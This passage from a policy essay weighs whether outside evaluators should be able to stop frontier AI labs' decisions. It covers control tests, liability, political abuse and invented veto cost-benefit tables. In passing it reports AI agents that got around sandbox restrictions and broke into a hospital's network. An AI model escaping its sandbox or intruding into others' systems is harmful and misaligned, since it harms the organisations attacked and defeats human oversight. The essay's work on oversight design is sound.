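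The timetable also works only if the break-in is over. If the agent were still inside the hospital's network on March 1, waiting until Thursday to approach the board would be far too slow. The agreement should let the evaluator alert the hospital and the agency the same day, while the company is still checking the logs.

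## Should outsiders be able to stop a decision?

The evaluator in the hospital case could warn the company, its board and perhaps a government agency, but she couldn't make the lab switch off the agent. METR and Apollo have no such power either. Even people who take the risks of AI seriously disagree about whether an outsider should have that power, and over which decisions.

### Why a report may not be enough

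A lab that delays a model usually loses money. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. An executive in that position may sincerely find the reassuring reading of an ambiguous test more convincing than the alarming one.

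Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes two Axios journalists who concluded from the labs' own statements that the people building AI "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race. Political Wire added that the companies might just want rules that keep out new competitors.

A company can also withdraw its promises. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was less critical. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose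 model predicts that keeping up the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and could end it as soon as it made the company lose its lead.

OpenAI's leaders published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that the essay specified no role for government and no means of enforcement.

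Finally, a report may arrive too late, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models did. OpenAI's own engineers saw the first signs of trouble in May but did not understand them until July. An outsider who had to prove the danger before acting would probably have been just as slow, so the power to stop a decision is useful only if outsiders can use it on incomplete evidence.

Lifland accepts that, because nobody can yet measure these risks well, any decision to block a model will be a contested judgment. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving governments the power to block internal training as well as releases, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

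### Four tests of control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done. The person must be able to act while it can still change the outcome, and must have something to lose by not acting. The paper does not count warning, auditing or publishing as control. Some decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, are irreversible, and the only real control over them is to prevent them.

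By this definition, METR has about half the powers it would need at Anthropic. It can detect a problem and challenge a decision, but it can't stop or reverse one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every lab to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A communications department could answer all three with a page of good intentions, so they propose four tests. An answer should contain:

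1. the name of a person who owns the decision;
2. the date when the arrangement took effect, or will;
3. a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
4. a stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers, or else an admission that neither has happened.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a named chair, Kolter, and a starting date, but it fails the last two tests because Kolter won't say whether it has ever halted a release. It could pass the fourth by admitting that it never has. A high number of stops might reflect either a vigilant supervisor or a reckless lab. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative, though a lab could inflate that number by proposing something extreme and then giving way.

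For now, they ask labs only to publish their answers. Later, a contract would let an outside supervisor stop a lab from starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). All participating labs would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no lab paid its own supervisor.

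They cite the summer's break-ins to justify giving a supervisor the power to block a decision to let agents leave a sandbox. As worded, that power might not have helped, because OpenAI never decided to let its agents out. The supervisor would have needed the power to keep OpenAI from resuming its tests after the agents first got around their restrictions.

The paper lists fifty older mechanisms for saying no, including football referees and rocket launches, where a single controller's "no-go" holds the countdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues present them as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if labs took their advice.

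### The case for leaving the decision with the company

In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, David Sacks took the opposite view and described the fears about AI as "becoming a panic". One argument for leaving safety to developers is that they are liable when something goes wrong. Amodei wants to keep them liable, and says that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. But he doesn't think lawsuits are enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, because even with the threat of lawsuits, a company's incentives don't match the public's.

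The mismatch between what a company loses and what the public loses is greatest in the worst disasters. A court can award damages only after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. If Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion, as analysts expected, it would lose no more in a $5 trillion disaster than in a $2 trillion one, although the public would lose $3 trillion more.

Companies also know their own systems best. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to test them. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers with full access to their models still can't eliminate false answers, so it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as safe. It adds that certification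 would then create "a false sense of security".

This is a good argument against official certificates, but it also weakens the case for trusting the developer. If the people who built a model can't predict what it will do, their confidence in it deserves less weight. An outsider with the power to stop a decision could use it without certifying anything. They would only need a good reason to wait, such as a missing test or a monitor that doesn't cover every agent.

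Critics of official approval worry most about delay. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that American safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that the need for approval has held back promising medicines. Officials may be too cautious because they can lose their jobs for approving a harmful product, while hardly anyone notices the patients who would have benefited if a useful one had been approved sooner.

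A deadline would prevent the worst delays, and the government's request in June held up the general release of GPT-5.6 for only twelve days. The rules should also exempt urgent fixes, so that a lab that discovers a serious jailbreak can install a new safeguard without waiting for an outsider to approve it.

Political abuse is harder to prevent. The Cato Institute (2026) expects that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would punish companies the government disliked. In May, the Center for Data Innovation asked readers to imagine how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if officials could easily have delayed all the company's commercial models. In June, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

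Giving the decision to technical experts may not solve the problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies go to court would make abuse harder, though a company might lose months of sales before it won.

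A private evaluator is less exposed to the White House but more dependent on the lab. It may also have a legal advantage in the United States. An article on the website of Encode, an AI advocacy group, warns that if models count partly as speech, requiring government approval might be an unconstitutional "prior restraint". A lab could avoid that problem by signing a contract that lets a private evaluator stop a decision, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

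Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, makes a different objection, quoted in the same article. She argues that barriers to release wouldn't reduce the risks from internal use, and would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts can't examine. Her objection is strong against a veto that covers only releases, but weaker against Amodei's proposal, which also covers training and internal use. Parekh calls that proposal close to a licence to train.

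Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, would leave decisions about individual models with the labs. SmarterX reports that he wants government-certified auditors to check each lab against its own published safety framework. This would limit political interference in releases, but as with Illinois's audits, a lab with a weak framework might pass.

### Less careful rivals

An outsider who blocks a careful lab's decision may help a careless lab. Just Security asked what would happen if the next model like Mythos came from a lab that favoured rapid release, or from one that published the weights, which nobody could then withdraw. The article argues for more democratic control over AI, but it also gives a reason not to limit that control to labs that volunteer. Amodei applies the same argument to countries when he worries about authoritarian states.

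As a remedy, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stop power take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, as with some treaties, though it would not bind foreign labs that stayed out. Lifland's group would go much further, pausing AI research at once and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, research would resume as slowly as possible.

The argument about rivals is stronger for some decisions than for others. If a competitor already sells a similar model, blocking a release prevents little harm. But if a lab is about to restart a test from which its agents have already escaped, stopping the test protects anyone the agents would have attacked, whatever other labs are doing.

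### An invented calculation

A simple formula helps to compare the benefit of a veto with its cost. The numbers here are invented. A veto over releases is worth having when

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*,

where *p* is the chance that a release is seriously harmful, *d* is the chance that the outsider stops a harmful release, *H* is the harm this avoids, *f* is the chance that the outsider stops a safe release, and *C* is the cost of that delay. The left side is the average harm the veto prevents per release. The right side is the average cost of its mistakes.

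Suppose *p* is 2%, *d* is 50%, *f* is 10% and *C* is $50 million. The left side is then 0.01 × *H* and the right side is $4.9 million, so the veto is worth having if *H* exceeds $490 million. If the outsider stops safe releases twice as often, *H* has to be twice as large.

| Change to the example | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $490 million |
| *f* doubles to 20% | $980 million |
| *d* falls to 10%, the same as *f* | $2.45 billion |
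| *C* rises to $500 million | $4.9 billion |
| *p* falls to 0.2% | $4.99 billion |

When *d* equals *f*, the outsider can't tell dangerous releases from safe ones, so it is in effect delaying releases at random. That would still be worthwhile if the possible disaster were large enough, because a random delay would sometimes prevent it.

The formula assumes that a stop prevents all the harm and that delaying a harmful model costs nothing. It leaves out the outsider's salary and any effect on the lab's behaviour. It also adds deaths and lost revenue together as amounts of money, which many people would reject.

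The most doubtful assumption is that, without the veto, the company would have released every harmful model. If a memo would have prevented four-fifths of the releases that the outsider rightly stops, the veto adds only the remaining fifth, so *d* falls to 10% and *H* must exceed $2.45 billion. With the original *d*, if half the harm would have happened anyway through a competitor's model, *H* must exceed $980 million. But a lab that expects a veto may prepare more carefully, which would reduce the harm even if the outsider never stops a release.

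The cost of $50 million may be too low for a leading model. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned that much in less than seven hours, although its existing models would keep selling during a delay. *C* should also include what customers lose by waiting.

California's law treats damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic. With the original numbers, a veto would be worthwhile even for harms half that size. But few ordinary updates have a 2% chance of doing that much damage. The calculation supports a veto over a few dangerous decisions, but gives little reason to make every release wait for an outsider's approval.

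### Between a memo and a permanent veto

Under a duty to respond, outsiders can't block a good decision by mistake, because the lab can always go ahead. Sweden has a comparable arrangement for new laws. A council of senior judges says publicly whether a bill is legally sound, and the government can ignore the opinion but has to do so openly. A duty to respond may be enough when a lab cares about its reputation, but a lab in a hurry can quickly write plausible reasons for going ahead.

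The other designs let an outsider stop a decision, but limit how long the stop lasts or who can impose it. The table compares them using the same invented 2% chance of a harmful release.

| Design | *d* | *f* | *C* | *H* must exceed | Average net benefit per release if *H* is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent veto | 50% | 10% | $50 million | $490 million | $95 million |
| Delay that expires | 25% | 10% | $10 million | $196 million | $49 million |
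| Two bodies must agree to stop | 25% | 1% | $50 million | $98 million | $50 million |
| Either of two bodies can stop | 75% | 19% | $50 million | $621 million | $141 million |
| Veto with an appeal that corrects half the mistaken stops | 50% | 5% | $50 million | $245 million | $98 million |

The weaker powers are worth having at lower levels of harm, because their mistakes do less damage. For a $10 billion disaster, though, the best design in the table lets either body stop the release, even though it also stops nearly a fifth of safe releases.

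A delay that expires gives the outsider time to finish a test and the company time to reconsider. One such proposal would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that an understaffed agency would therefore delay releases without checking them properly. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

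Defining triggers in advance makes a stop more predictable. Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. A lab could likewise agree that certain events would automatically halt a test. Triggers also make it harder for an official to single out an unpopular company. But they can take years to define. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

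Requiring two bodies to agree protects a lab from one mistaken or hostile outsider. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a bill under which private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This process sets a high bar for stopping a release and could take weeks. The table also assumes that the two bodies make mistakes independently. If both relied on the same test results from the lab, a second opinion would add much less protection.

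For irreversible decisions, the rule should be reversed, so that both bodies must agree before the lab goes ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to the two officers who must turn their keys together to launch a nuclear missile. A lab that wanted to publish the weights of a very capable model would need approval from both bodies, so either could block the release.

An appeal helps only if it is quick and goes to someone who didn't make the original decision. If the company's own management decided the appeal, it could overrule the veto, which would then have no more force than a memo. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing the name and reasons of anyone who overrides a stop. They also propose that supervisors record decisions not to act, because a timid supervisor can be as dangerous as an overzealous one. For example, the Swiss regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for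 years but didn't use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

A lab could agree to most of these designs by contract. But a lab told to stop years of work might withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country, so lasting power over training runs and major releases would require a law.

A contract would be enough for smaller decisions, such as the hospital case. The lab could agree in advance that if its logs show an agent inside another organisation's computers, the evaluator may have that agent switched off for 72 hours. An independent body could extend the stop, and the lab could appeal the next day. If the "hospital" turned out to be a fake the lab had built for a test, the lab would have lost three days of one agent's work.
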